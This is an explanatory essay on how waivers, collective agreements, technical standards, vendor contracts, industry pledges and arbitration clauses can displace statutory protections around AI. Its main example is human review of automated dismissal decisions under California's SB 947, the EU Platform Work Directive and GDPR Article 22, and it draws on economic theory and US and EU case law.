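# When negotiated private agreements displace statutory AI protections

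## What does it mean for a private agreement to displace a legal protection?

A statutory protection is a right or duty that a legislature creates for the benefit of workers, consumers or the public. Some recent ones concern artificial intelligence, and either limit what a company may do with software that scores or ranks people or place safety duties on the companies that build AI systems. A private agreement displaces a statutory protection when it prevents people from relying on that protection as the legislature wrote it. The agreement may be an employment contract, a union contract, a technical standard, a contract between two businesses or a public pledge. These work very differently, and an invented case helps to tell them apart.

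Suppose a parcel company uses software to score its drivers on late deliveries, route changes and customer complaints. One driver's score falls below a cutoff, the software recommends dismissal, and the company sends a termination notice that evening. No manager opens the file, which would have shown that the late deliveries all fell in a week when the driver's van kept breaking down. The software is an automated decision system, meaning that it scores, ranks or recommends in a way that assists or replaces a human decision about a person. Suppose also that a statute requires a person to review any dismissal that rests on such a system.

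Real laws come close to this. California's governor signed SB 947 on September 30, 2026, and it becomes operative on July 1, 2027. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss. An employer that relies primarily on one must direct a human to corroborate the decision, using the underlying data or other material such as personnel files and witness interviews, and may not use the output if the human cannot corroborate it. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), the Platform Work Directive, covers people who get work through digital platforms. It requires a human to make any decision to end a worker's contract or close a worker's account. It also gives workers a right to an explanation and, if they ask for a review, to a written answer within two weeks. Member states had until December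 2, 2026 to write it into national law.

The protection at stake is the human check. Neither law guarantees the driver's job, so a human may read the whole file and still dismiss the driver.

### Five agreements and one dismissal

Suppose the driver signed an employment contract with a clause giving up human review. That clause is a waiver, an agreement by a protected person (or their representative) to give up a statutory protection. Its effect depends on whether the legislature wrote a mandatory rule or a default rule. If the rule is mandatory, the parties cannot change it by agreement, so the clause has no force and the company broke the law. If it is a default rule, it applies only when the parties have not agreed otherwise, so the clause holds and the dismissal stands.

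Employment statutes are mostly mandatory. Davidov and Estlund (2026), in *Non-Waivability In Labour Law*, call it "almost a trite proposition" that employees cannot waive rights secured in legislation. Some exceptions rest on the economic argument that a worker may prefer higher pay to a given protection. Davidov (2020), in *Nonwaivability in Labour Law*, discusses at length a British exception in which regulations cap the working week at 48 hours but let an individual employee opt out.

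A law can also be waivable in part. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, headed *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them significantly. The right does not apply if the processing is necessary for a contract or the person explicitly consents. Even then the company must keep safeguards in place, and the Irish Data Protection Commission's guide, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, lists human intervention among them. A driver who validly consented would lose the protection against a fully automated dismissal but could still ask for a person to step in. The floor is the part of a protection that the parties cannot waive. Davidov lists "floor of rights" as another name for mandatory rules, which fits a statute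 that permits no waiver at all, but under Article 22 the floor is only part of the protection.

A union may instead sign the waiver in a collective agreement, which is a contract on working conditions between a union and an employer or employers' association. The waiver then applies to every driver the agreement covers, including those who voted against it. Individual employees usually cannot waive employment protections, but some countries let unions modify or remove them. *Union Dispossession of Labour Protection* compares the United States and Germany on this point. SB 947 lets a union contract waive the whole law if the contract meets certain conditions.

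A derogation is a departure from a statute that the statute itself permits, usually by collective agreement. It can change a protection without removing it. For example, a statute might let the union and the company replace the manager's review with a joint panel, while still requiring that a person look at the driver's file. Under the Platform Work Directive, member states may allow collective agreements to set different arrangements from those in its articles on health and safety and on consultation. This permission does not extend to the article that reserves dismissal decisions to human beings.

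**The recognized standard.** Here nobody waives anything. Change the facts slightly: a reviewer did open the driver's file, for four seconds, and clicked "approve". The company followed a recognized technical standard on human oversight, which calls for a trained reviewer and a log of each decision, and it has both. What the standard does for the company depends on the legal effect that the legislature attached to it:

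- Under a presumption of conformity, the court starts from the position that a company following the standard complied with the law. The driver can still win by showing the contrary, and the log with its four seconds may be enough.
- Under a safe harbor, the company escapes some or all liability if it meets stated conditions. The driver may prove that the review was a sham and still recover nothing.
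- An affirmative defense defeats the claim even where a violation occurred, but the company has to prove it. If the company cannot produce its training records, the defense fails.

The last two overlap, because a legislature can write a safe harbor as an affirmative defense. A code of practice is a document of detailed commitments that companies may adopt to show that they meet broader legal duties. It can serve the same purpose as a standard, and the EU has one for developers of general-purpose AI.

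Not every rule about the burden of proof is an affirmative defense. Under SB 947, once someone shows that an automated decision system was behind a disciplinary decision, the employer must demonstrate that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules on review and notice. An affirmative defense excuses an employer that broke the law, but an employer that meets this burden has shown that it complied. Presumptions can also favor the worker. The Platform Work Directive presumes an employment relationship where the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls a worker, whatever the contract calls the relationship, and the platform must prove otherwise.

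The parcel company bought its scoring software, and its contract with the vendor makes the vendor responsible for human review and for any claims that follow. In the simplest version, this affects only the two companies. If the driver sues the parcel company and wins, the parcel company recovers the money from the vendor. SB 947 makes it hard for the contract to remove the parcel company's own liability to the driver, because the bill defines an employer to include anyone who controls working conditions "through an agent or any other person". But a legislature could let the companies decide which of them carries the duty. If they chose the vendor, the driver would have a claim only against a company the driver has never dealt with, which may be abroad or short of money. To prevent something similar in subcontracting chains, the Platform Work Directive requires member states to give people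 who work through an intermediary the same level of protection as those who contract directly with the platform. Where appropriate, states must provide for joint and several liability, which lets the worker claim the full sum from either company.

**The industry pledge.** Finally, suppose the delivery companies publicly promise to have a person review every dismissal, and the legislature repeals the statute in return. The promise may repeat the old statute word for word, but if the parcel company breaks it, the driver has no statute to sue under and was never a party to the promise.

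A recent pledge in the United States has the same form, though it concerns the safety of advanced AI rather than dismissals. On September 29, 2026, six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House, which covers internal controls and independent audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a sign that the country will stick to self-regulation for major developers. President Trump called the document "morally binding", but according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), it sets out no consequences for a company that ignores it.

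### The right, the proof and the forum

"Displace" is a loose word for these five situations, because it runs together three separate questions.

One question is whether the substantive right changes, which depends on what the company owed the driver on the evening of the dismissal. If the right to human review had been validly waived or repealed by then, the company owed no review and the driver has nothing to enforce.

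Another question is whether only the way of proving compliance changes. A company owes the driver the same review whether or not it follows a recognized standard. Following the standard changes what the court assumes at the start and who has to bring the evidence.

An agreement may also change only the forum or the remedy, meaning who hears the claim, whom it is against, and what the driver can get. The vendor contract can do this, and so can an arbitration clause, in which the driver agrees to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The arbitration clause does not change the statutory duty of human review.

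A clause like this recently reached the US Supreme Court in *Flowers Foods, Inc. v. Brock* (2026). Angelo Brock, who delivered packaged baked goods from a Colorado warehouse to local stores, had signed an arbitration agreement but sued the producer, alleging that it had underpaid him and other distributors. The Federal Arbitration Act makes courts enforce many such agreements but exempts the employment contracts of workers engaged in interstate commerce. The company argued that the exemption cannot cover a driver who never leaves the state and never touches a vehicle that does. The justices unanimously rejected that rule because Brock's route could be the last leg of an interstate journey. They did not decide whether it mattered that he had signed through a company he owned, so it is unclear whether the parcel company in the running case could send its driver to arbitration. Bloomberg Government's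 *Justices' Ruling Will Help Gig Workers Take Companies to Court* (2026) expects the decision to help drivers for programs such as Amazon Flex, but says it is far from certain to help many Instacart and DoorDash workers.

The three questions are harder to separate in a dispute than in theory. Davidov treats American arbitration agreements as in effect a waiver of access to justice, because they can also rule out class actions, which makes labor rights extremely difficult to enforce. SB 947 sets a civil penalty of $500 per violation, and a driver who must pursue a small claim alone may well not bother.

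It then matters who else can bring the claim. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce SB 947, and neither is a party to the driver's arbitration clause. Another California law lets an employee sue for penalties on the state's behalf. In *Viking River Cruises, Inc. v. Moriana* (2022), the US Supreme Court majority found that the Federal Arbitration Act does not categorically require courts to enforce a waiver of standing to sue for absent parties.

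Rules of proof can have a similar effect. If a driver can rebut a presumption only with the reviewer's log but cannot get the log, the chance to rebut it is of little use. That is one reason to read a presumption together with the rules on evidence. The Platform Work Directive, for example, requires that courts be able to order a platform to disclose relevant evidence in its control.

### Who consents

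The designs also differ in whose agreement they need. The table adds the arbitration clause to the five versions of the case.

| Agreement | Who consents | What changes for the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver in the driver's contract | The driver | The right, if the rule is a default; nothing, if it is mandatory |
| Arbitration clause | The driver | The forum |
| Waiver in a union contract | The union, for the drivers it represents | The right, as far as the statute permits |
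| Recognized standard | The company alone | The proof; under a safe harbor or affirmative defense, the remedy |
| Contract with the vendor | Two companies | Whom the driver can hold responsible |
| Pledge in place of a statute | Companies and politicians | The right, which no longer exists in law |

Consent means different things in different rows. A driver usually signs whatever contract the company offers, and Davidov explains that labor lawyers generally assume an employee's waiver is the employer's decision, not the employee's free choice. He also argues that consent comes in degrees, and that the law may reasonably expect more of it from a weaker party giving up legislated rights than from two corporations. The union has more bargaining power than the driver and can get something in exchange, but a driver in the minority has consented only in the sense that the union represents all the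 drivers.

The standard is only loosely an "agreement", because the company chooses to follow a document and the drivers have no power to refuse. Both parties to the vendor contract fully consent, but neither is the person who may lose by it. With the pledge, neither the driver nor anyone bargaining for the driver agreed to the exchange. Voters do elect the legislature that repealed the statute, but that is true of every repeal and is not the same as the driver's consent.

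### Agreements that add to the floor

Suppose now that the union contract adds to the statute's protections. Two people must review each dismissal, a union representative may attend, and the company owes back pay if the software was wrong. This agreement displaces no legal protection, because the driver keeps the statutory review and has a contractual claim on top of it.

Many laws expressly leave room for stronger protections from other sources. SB 947 does not override city or county ordinances that give employees equal or greater protection, and the Platform Work Directive lets member states encourage collective agreements that are more favorable to workers. According to *Hungarian Steps Towards Freedom Of Contract*, individual agreements in Hungary have been allowed to depart from the statute in the employee's favor since 1992, with minor exceptions. The paper also describes a growing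 number of newer exceptions that allow departures to the employee's detriment.

An agreement can also leave a worker worse off without displacing any protection. Niezna and Davidov (2023), in *Consent in Contracts of Employment*, give the example of an employee who agrees to a pay cut but still earns more than the minimum wage. The employee loses money, but the statute never guaranteed the higher wage. Similarly, if the parcel company had been giving its drivers two reviews and the union agreed to go back to the one the statute requires, the drivers would lose a benefit but keep the protection.

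Agreements that remove a statutory protection but add other benefits are harder to classify. A drivers' union contract, for example, might drop human review but triple severance pay. The contract displaces human review if it is compared with the statute clause by clause, but it might count as more favorable to the drivers if it is compared as a package. Which comparison applies depends on the statute.

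## Why would a legislature let people bargain around a protection?

The basic case for letting people waive a protection is that a mandatory rule can stop a deal that both sides want. For example, a drivers' union that gives up human review in return for triple severance pay may have made a good trade, if the drivers prefer the money and the company would rather pay it than hire reviewers.

The legislature still has to choose where the bargaining starts. *Switching the Default Rule* (Sunstein, 2002) compares two options. With a waivable employers' right, the employer holds the entitlement and the worker may try to buy it. This is mostly how American common law works, since the employer may dismiss a worker for any reason or none if the contract doesn't cover dismissal. With a waivable workers' right, the worker holds the entitlement and the employer has to buy it. A statute guaranteeing human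 review "unless the driver agrees otherwise" would create this second kind of right.

A legislature can also regulate the price of giving up a protection. American overtime law lets employees give up the 40-hour week, but only for time-and-a-half pay. The Model Employment Termination Act of 1991, a draft for states to adopt, would have let workers waive protection against dismissal without cause if the employer promised severance pay.

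### Filling gaps and forcing disclosure

Contracts leave things out, so courts need default rules to fill the gaps. One approach is to choose the rule that most parties would have agreed on, which saves them the trouble of writing it down. "Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts", a 1989 article by Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner, set out another approach, the penalty default. The lawmaker deliberately picks a rule that the better-informed party dislikes. To escape the rule, that party has to propose a different term, and the other side learns something from the proposal.

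Suppose the parcel company's drivers assume that a person reads the file before anyone loses a job, and the company knows that nobody does. If the default is no review, the company has no reason to correct them. But if the law requires review unless a driver waives it, the company must ask each driver to sign a waiver, and the driver then learns that the job comes without review.

Sunstein thinks this matters at work because employees overestimate their rights. He cites surveys by Pauline Kim in which employees generally believed that an employer needs a good reason to fire them, which is usually false in the United States. He suggests that people assume the law is whatever they think would be fair. Some anecdotal evidence suggests that a default can correct this mistake. After courts began treating employers' vague assurances as promises of job security, employers in Michigan started telling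 staff plainly that they had no such security.

But a disclosure helps only if the worker believes it. Estlund (2002), in *How Wrong Are Employees About Their Rights and Why Does It Matter?*, notes that most employees don't believe a standard disclaimer of job security. She prefers a right not to be fired without cause, which workers could waive only under strict requirements that they understand the waiver. She concedes that they might still have no real choice about signing. Estreicher (2002) objects that employers also make mistakes, since they overestimate how far the law regulates dismissals, and he asks why only the workers' error should count.

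### Does the starting point matter?

The Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase, holds that if bargaining costs nothing, the parties reach the same result whichever of them holds the right at the start. Suppose, using invented figures, that a driver has a 1 in 100 chance each year of a wrongful dismissal that a human reviewer would have caught, and that the dismissal would cost the driver $30,000. Review is then worth $300 a year to the driver. If it costs the company $120 a year, the driver gets the review whoever starts with the right. If the company starts with the right to skip review, the driver can accept $200 less in pay in exchange for review, and both gain. If the driver starts with the right to review, the company would have to offer at least $300 to buy it, and will not, because skipping review would save only $120.

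Sunstein argues that real people do not behave like this, because they put a higher value on what they already hold, which economists call the endowment effect. He asked two groups of about 75 law students to imagine a law firm job paying $120,000. One group had two weeks of vacation, and the median student would give up at most $6,000 in salary for two more. The other group already had a waivable right to the extra two weeks, and the median student would accept no less than $13,000 to give it up. No money changed hands in this survey, but car insurance shows a similar pattern. New Jersey's default policy was cheaper and excluded the right to sue, and about 20 percent of drivers paid extra for that right. Pennsylvania's default policy included the right at a higher price, and 75 percent of drivers kept it.

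If parties tend to keep whatever default the law sets, the usual economic test of efficiency cannot determine which default to choose. In Sunstein's example, a worker would pay $200 for job security that the employer would sell for $250, so the worker goes without it. If the worker instead holds the right from the start and will not sell it for less than $300, the worker keeps it, and both outcomes are efficient given who held the right initially.

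The worker also does not necessarily get richer. Sunstein cites studies finding that after workers' compensation and parental leave laws passed, many workers lost almost as much in wages as they gained in benefits, though unionized workers may have escaped the cut after workers' compensation. The legislature still has to judge which starting point leaves people better off, and Sunstein doubts that the higher figures always reflect a real gain. The students who held out for $13,000 may not have noticed that turning down $12,000 is also a cost.

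### When a waiver makes both sides better off

A waiver makes the company and the worker better off in total if, and only if, the protection costs the company more than it is worth to the worker. The price of the waiver determines who gains.

Suppose the driver has never seen the software make a mistake and puts the chance of a wrongful dismissal at 1 in 600 instead of 1 in 100. Sunstein (2001), in *Human Behavior and the Law of Work*, lists excessive optimism among the traits that may distort workers' bargains. At 1 in 600, review looks worth $50 a year, so the driver accepts the company's offer of $60 to waive it. The driver gives up review worth $300 for $60 and loses $240. The company saves $120, pays $60 and gains $60. Together they are $180 worse off, although both signed willingly. An informed union would demand at least $300 and the company would pay no more than $120, so there would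 be no waiver.

Human review is worth less if the company already has a good grievance procedure, in which a joint panel reverses most wrongful dismissals within days. A human check before dismissal would then prevent a lasting loss only once in 750 driver-years, which makes it worth $40. If the driver waives it for $80, the driver and the company each gain $40. A mandatory rule would prevent this deal, and so would a driver who overrates the risk and holds out for $150. Sunstein raises the same possibility about job security, where workers may hold on to a right that does them little good and end up with a worse package overall.

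With these figures, a mandatory rule wastes $80 per driver where a good grievance procedure exists, and a waivable rule wastes $180 per driver where drivers misjudge the risk. If those are the only two kinds of workplace, the mandatory rule does better once the second kind makes up more than about 31 percent of the total. This comparison counts a dollar to the company the same as a dollar to the driver, which many people would reject. It also depends on the real share of each kind of workplace, which nobody knows.

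The timing of a waiver affects how well informed the worker is. American age discrimination law lets workers waive claims over past violations but not future ones. A driver who settles after being dismissed knows roughly what the claim is worth, while a new recruit would have to guess the value of any future claim.

### Why an informed worker may still sign

Better information would not solve everything, because a driver who knows that review is worth $300 might still waive it for $60. Suppose the job pays $5,000 a year more than the next best one, and the driver suspects that refusing the company's $60 offer would make the company see them as a troublemaker and add 5 percentage points to the chance of losing the job. That risk costs $250, so refusing leaves the driver with $50 (the $300 review less the $250 risk), which is less than the $60 for signing.

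A company may be right to suspect a recruit who insists on keeping human review, because that recruit may expect to need it. Once most recruits sign the waiver to avoid suspicion, refusing stands out even more. Every driver could sign and still prefer that nobody did. A mandatory rule helps in a way that advice cannot, because recruits no longer have to say whether they will waive. Sunstein's vacation experiment deliberately excluded this problem by telling students to assume that bargaining could have no bad consequences for them.

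Unequal bargaining power is a weaker argument against letting people waive a protection than it first appears. A company strong enough to make an informed driver give up a review worth $300 to the driver, for nothing in return, saves the $120 the review costs. If it instead kept the review and cut pay by $250, it would be $130 better off, and the driver would lose $250 rather than $300. On this view, a powerful employer cuts pay and keeps any protection that is worth more to workers than it costs to provide. But employers often cannot cut pay so precisely, because of minimum wages and posted pay scales, and because workers resent a visible pay cut more than a clause on page nine of a contract. Unequal power therefore does harm mainly when workers are poorly informed or pay is hard to adjust, and both conditions are common in the low-paid jobs where scoring software is used.

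### Slippery defaults

So far the company has only made an offer and waited. Willis (2013), in *When Nudges Fail*, studied what happens when a firm actively tries to get people to opt out of a default. She calls a default "slippery" if fewer people stay in it than the lawmaker intended.

Her main case is a US banking rule that took effect in 2010. Banks had been charging customers who overdrew their accounts at a cash machine or with a debit card. The typical debit card overdraft was about $20 and the typical fee was $27, equivalent to an annual interest rate of over 7,000 percent if the customer repaid in a week. The rule banned these fees unless the customer agreed to them. Regulators expected most people to stay with the default because automatic enrollment had worked so well in retirement saving, where one company's participation rate rose from 37 to 86 percent. As safeguards, they also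 required banks to give customers a separate notice, get their active agreement, and offer the same account terms to those who did not agree.

At one large bank, 53 percent of customers who had overdrawn ten or more times a year agreed to the fees within months, compared with 21 percent of those who had overdrawn fewer than four times. A federal study of several large banks found a lower figure for the heaviest users, 45 percent, and Willis warns that the sources differ widely. Still, in these sources the people the rule was meant to protect were the most likely to give up its protection.

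Banks got customers to agree mostly within the letter of the rule. They telephoned frequent overdrafters at home, posted staff beside cash machines, and blocked online banking until the customer clicked yes or no. In one survey, almost half of those who had agreed said they did so partly to stop the marketing. Nearly two-thirds wanted to avoid bounced checks, which the rule did not affect. More than three-quarters of people who had overdrawn said they would rather have the card refused than pay a $35 fee, which makes it less likely that those who agreed simply wanted the service.

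Willis concludes that a protective default will fail when four things are true:

- a motivated firm opposes it;
- the firm has access to the people it protects;
- the choice is confusing;
- people are unsure what they want.

Retirement saving is as confusing as overdrafts, and employers have as much access to their staff as banks have to their customers. But retirement saving has no opponent, since employers and pension providers generally gain when workers save.

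The parcel company would meet all four conditions. It saves $120 a year for each driver who waives, it hands out the paperwork, few recruits can judge scoring software, and most have never thought about whether they want a reviewer. It also has more power over its drivers than a bank has over its customers, because ignoring a manager is riskier than ignoring a bank's calls.

Researchers disagree about how far better rules for opting out could help. In *Regulating Opt-Out*, Ayres (2012) argues that contract theorists have spent decades on which default to set and too little time on what the law should require before anyone can displace it. Stricter requirements should screen out careless waivers. In *Rethinking Nudge*, Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2021) show why requirements that only add information may not be enough. When learning about the options takes a lot of effort, people may leave a default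 without learning anything. The paper calls this "uninformed opt-out".

Willis is more pessimistic. She thinks that rules strong enough to hold the default in place would constrain firms so much that they would amount to ordinary regulation, and that the constitutional protection of commercial speech would block some of them. A credit card rule from the same period supports her view. It also required consent before issuers could charge a fee, in its case for exceeding the credit limit, but it came with mandatory limits that in practice held the fee to $35 a month. The limits removed most of the profit from the waiver, so most issuers decided that persuading customers to consent was not worth the cost, and the default held.

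### Harm to people outside the contract

In all these cases the person who signs is the person who loses. The case for waiver is much weaker when somebody else does.

Suppose an AI developer sells a powerful model to a business customer, and a safety test would cost $2 million. Skipping the test adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that does $500 million of damage to the customer and $5 billion to outsiders who have dealt with neither company. The customer's expected loss is $0.5 million, and the outsiders' is $5 million. If the developer skips the test and takes $1 million off the price, the developer gains $1 million and the customer gains $0.5 million. Even if both companies are perfectly informed and equally powerful, the price will not account for the outsiders' loss. The outsiders cannot bargain, because nobody knows in advance who they will be.

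Liability law can make the price reflect some of that harm, because a developer that outsiders can sue has to count what it would pay them. But a developer with $1 billion in assets cannot pay $5 billion, so it counts at most $1 million of the $5 million in expected harm. The two companies still gain $0.5 million by skipping the test. A legislature that wants the test done has to require it, or require insurance large enough to cover the accident.

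Human review has a smaller version of this problem. A reviewer who finds that the software penalizes drivers for van breakdowns has found a fault that affects the whole fleet, but a driver deciding whether to waive review has no reason to consider what the other drivers would lose.

### Letting industry write the details

A different argument supports codes and technical standards, where companies choose how to meet a duty instead of bargaining out of it. A legislature can require "human review" without knowing how many files a person can read properly in an hour, or which warning signs the software's screen hides. The companies that build and use the software know, or can find out. A law like SB 947 or the Platform Work Directive applies only months or years after it passes, and by then a company may have replaced its scoring software. An industry committee can revise a standard sooner,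 without waiting for a legislative vote.

The standard objection is capture, meaning that an industry bends the rules that are supposed to govern it. Companies are useful drafters because they know the industry well, but that knowledge also makes their drafts hard for anyone else to check. They also have a strong financial reason to use this advantage. Suppose a real review costs $120 per driver per year, and a standard that asks only for a trained reviewer and a log lets a company comply for $5. A company with 10,000 drivers then saves $1.15 million a year, which easily pays for a full-time delegate to the drafting committee. Each driver has $300 at stake and will not send a delegate. Together the drivers have $3 million at stake, so a union could afford one, but it would need a seat on the committee.

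Weak rules can also help companies politically. Willis observes that a default that looks protective may do little more than defuse demands for real regulation, and a weak code could do the same.

Industry capture is a risk with negotiated standards, but companies also lobby legislatures, and a statute that nobody can update may protect people less than a mediocre standard. Much depends on whether a public body can reject or replace the industry's draft and has staff who understand it.

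### What the theory predicts

These arguments make predictions that could turn out to be wrong:

- Where an employer writes the form and saves money from each signature, most workers will sign, for little or nothing. If workers were really trading, some would refuse, and the price would rise with the risk they face.
- Unions will usually get something of similar value when they waive a right, provided they know what it is worth and can afford to say no. A weak or ill-informed union will sign much what an individual would.
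- A waivable protection will hold up better with a floor beneath it, because the floor limits what a company can gain by talking people out of the rest.
- Companies will divide liability between themselves sensibly, and pay little attention to outsiders unless the outsiders can recover from a company able to pay.
- Standards drafted without the people they protect will tend to codify what companies already do. Evidence against this would be a standard that forced leading companies to change expensive practices.

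## Can one person sign away an AI protection?

A person usually cannot sign away the protection itself, but can often sign away the practical means of enforcing it. American wage law is the clearest example of the first point.

Under the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which sets the federal minimum wage and overtime pay, an underpaid worker can recover the missing pay plus an equal sum in damages. In *Brooklyn Savings Bank v. O'Neil* (1945), a bank had not paid a night watchman his overtime. After he left, it offered him the overtime if he released all further claims. He accepted, then sued for the damages. The Supreme Court allowed the suit. It reasoned that Congress had created the right in the public interest, because workers had less bargaining power than employers, and that a private release could not defeat that purpose. The justices also worried that employers who obtained waivers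 would undercut competitors who paid in full. Similarly, if one parcel company could persuade its drivers to waive human review of AI decisions, its rivals would be under pressure to do the same.

Workers cannot waive the protections of the Fair Labor Standards Act, even if they sincerely do not want them. In *Tony and Susan Alamo Foundation v. Secretary of Labor* (1985), people who worked in a religious foundation's businesses for food and shelter testified that they were volunteers and expected no wages. The Supreme Court applied the Act anyway, because employers could otherwise press workers into giving the same testimony. Workers can still settle a claim for past wages, but since 1949 the safest route has been a payment that the Labor Department supervises.

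The California Consumer Privacy Act applies a similar rule to personal data. It voids any contract term that waives or limits a person's rights under the Act, including remedies and means of enforcement. Regulations under the Act, which companies must follow from January 2027, generally require a company that uses automated technology to make a significant decision, such as a dismissal, to let the person opt out or appeal to a human. A clause in which a California driver permanently gave up that choice would be void. But the Act expressly allows the driver not to opt out, which has the same effect as a waiver except that the driver can still opt out later.

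SB 947 has a union waiver but no equivalent for individuals. A much older provision of California's Civil Code bars private agreements from overriding a law made for a public reason, so an individual driver's waiver of SB 947 would almost certainly fail.

### Consent under Article 22

European data protection law gives individual consent a larger role. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows fully automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, based on explicit consent, or authorized by EU or national law. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the decision, and ask for a human to intervene.

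How far an employer can use these exceptions depends on how "necessary" and "consent" are interpreted. The EU's data protection regulators read "necessary" narrowly, so an employer that could reasonably decide in a less intrusive way cannot rely on the contract exception. A parcel company whose managers decided dismissals themselves until last year would struggle to show that it needs software to make those decisions alone. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the text so that a decision could count as necessary even if a human could have made it, which would remove most of that obstacle.

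Consent must be free, and a person can withdraw it at any time. The regulators' guidance treats consent at work as unlikely to be free, because employees can seldom refuse an employer without fearing the consequences. A driver's ticked box would therefore give the company little security. The EU's Court of Justice has limited companies' ability to avoid Article 22 by putting a person at the end of the process. In its 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score.

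Article 88 of the GDPR also lets member states set more specific rules for employment, including through collective agreements.

### The 48-hour week

EU employment law also allows a true individual waiver, and Britain's experience with it is the best available evidence on how such a waiver works. The Working Time Directive caps the average working week at 48 hours, but a member state may let individual workers agree to more. The employer must obtain the worker's agreement, must not penalize anyone who refuses, and must keep records that the authorities can inspect. In *Pfeiffer* (2004), a case about German ambulance crews, the Court of Justice held that each worker must agree individually, expressly and freely, so a contract clause that merely refers to a collective agreement is not enough.

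Britain allowed the opt-out from 1998. The worker signs a written agreement and can cancel it on seven days' notice, or up to three months' if the agreement says so. The directive's rest periods still apply to workers who sign, but they give limited protection. With eleven hours of rest a day and one day off a week, an employer could still ask for about 78 hours of work a week.

Estimates from around 2003, when the European Commission reviewed the directive, suggest that about a third of British workers had signed the opt-out, while only about 16 percent worked more than 48 hours. So at least half of those who signed gave up a limit they were not exceeding, which looks more like routine paperwork than a trade of hours for money. The Commission also noted that employers often presented the opt-out with the employment contract, when a recruit is least able to refuse. The directive's ban on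 penalizing refusal does little for a recruit who never gets the job and cannot prove why.

Some workers willingly signed the opt-out from the cap on working hours. Many long-hours workers wanted the overtime pay, and British surveys found that most would not have accepted shorter hours for less money. The cap was also easy to understand, so workers knew roughly what they were giving up, whereas a driver asked to waive human review would not. The European Parliament voted in 2008 to phase out the opt-out, but negotiations with national governments collapsed the following year and the opt-out survived.

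### How a waiver of procedure works

The US Supreme Court has held since the 1980s that a person who agrees to arbitrate a statutory claim keeps the statutory right and changes only who decides the claim. Most companies add a class-action waiver, so each person must bring the claim separately. Two decisions made these waivers hard to challenge.

In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple sued over $30.22 in sales tax on phones that AT&T had advertised as free. California courts treated most class-action waivers in consumer contracts as too unfair to enforce ("unconscionable") when the sums at stake were small. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the Federal Arbitration Act preempted that rule, because class proceedings would remove the informality that makes arbitration worthwhile. The ruling casts doubt on the part of California's privacy law that voids waivers of representative actions.

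*Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018) extended this to wages. Epic, a health software company, had emailed employees an agreement to arbitrate wage claims individually, and treated anyone who kept working as having accepted it. The Court again split 5–4 and held that federal labor law's protection of collective action did not override the agreement. Justice Ginsburg's dissent cited a companion case against the accounting firm Ernst & Young, in which an employee would have had to spend $200,000 to recover $1,867.02 in overtime and an equal amount in damages. That employee could not have waived the overtime under *O'Neil* but could, under *Epic*, waive the only affordable way to claim it.

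The high cost of proving a claim does not invalidate the waiver either. In *American Express v. Italian Colors Restaurant* (2013), the Court reasoned that people keep the right to pursue a remedy even when pursuing it makes no financial sense.

### Is arbitration cheaper and faster?

Defenders of arbitration reply that it is simpler than court and that class actions mostly enrich lawyers. AT&T's clause is their best example. The company paid the costs of any claim that was not frivolous, and promised at least $7,500 to a customer whose award exceeded its last settlement offer. For a customer willing to file over $30, those terms are better than waiting years for a share of a class settlement.

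Few people file for arbitration, though. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, studied arbitration clauses in financial products and published its main results in 2015. In cases filed in 2010 and 2011, arbitrators awarded consumers under $400,000 in total, including debt relief. Class settlements over five years totaled about $2.7 billion, with around 18 percent going to lawyers' fees and expenses. Industry groups pointed out that fewer than one in six class actions in the same study ended in a class settlement. The bureau banned class-action waivers in these contracts in 2017, and Congress repealed the ban within months.

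The evidence on employment is more mixed, partly because researchers compare different sets of cases. Alexander Colvin examined 3,945 employment arbitrations from 2003 to 2007 and found that employees won 21 percent of those that reached an award, a lower rate than in court trials. A 2019 report for the US Chamber of Commerce found that employees won 32 percent of arbitrations, compared with 11 percent of federal court cases, and that arbitration was faster. Judges dismiss many weak cases before trial, so employees' win rate in court looks higher if researchers count only trials and lower if they include early dismissals. Neither study can count workers who never file, who Cynthia Estlund argued in 2018 are the great majority of people with a claim that an arbitration clause covers.

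One way around the class-action waiver is to file thousands of individual claims at once. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate separately with more than 5,000 couriers, which exposed it to millions of dollars in fees. This works only when a law firm can find and sign up the claimants one by one. Even if the parcel company had 10,000 drivers and its software wrongly dismissed one in a hundred each year, only 100 people a year would have a claim, and many of them would not know the software was at fault.

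### Terms of service in chatbot cases

Chatbot companies use the same clauses, and their terms have had mixed results in court. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, lost twice in 2026 over its sign-up page. In *Skaggs v. X.ai*, decided in August, a user alleged that Grok had disclosed private information, and xAI tried to move the case to Texas under its terms. *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the notice about the terms appeared below a line for people who already had an account. The judge reasoned that a new user would stop reading at that line. The notice on the chat screen also failed.

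In October Judge Noël Wise refused to send *Rose v. X.AI* to arbitration because the notice was not reasonably conspicuous (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Force Arbitration in SuperGrok Auto-Renewal Class Action*, 2026). Devin Rose alleges that xAI renewed his $30 monthly subscription without clear warning and charged him for three more months. If that is true, he lost $90, an amount hardly anyone would arbitrate over alone.

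Both judges decided only that the user had not agreed to the terms. Neither held that such a clause would be invalid if the user had agreed, and Goldman thinks xAI could easily fix the page. A company that moves the notice above the button or adds a checkbox can probably enforce the same terms against everyone who signs up afterward.

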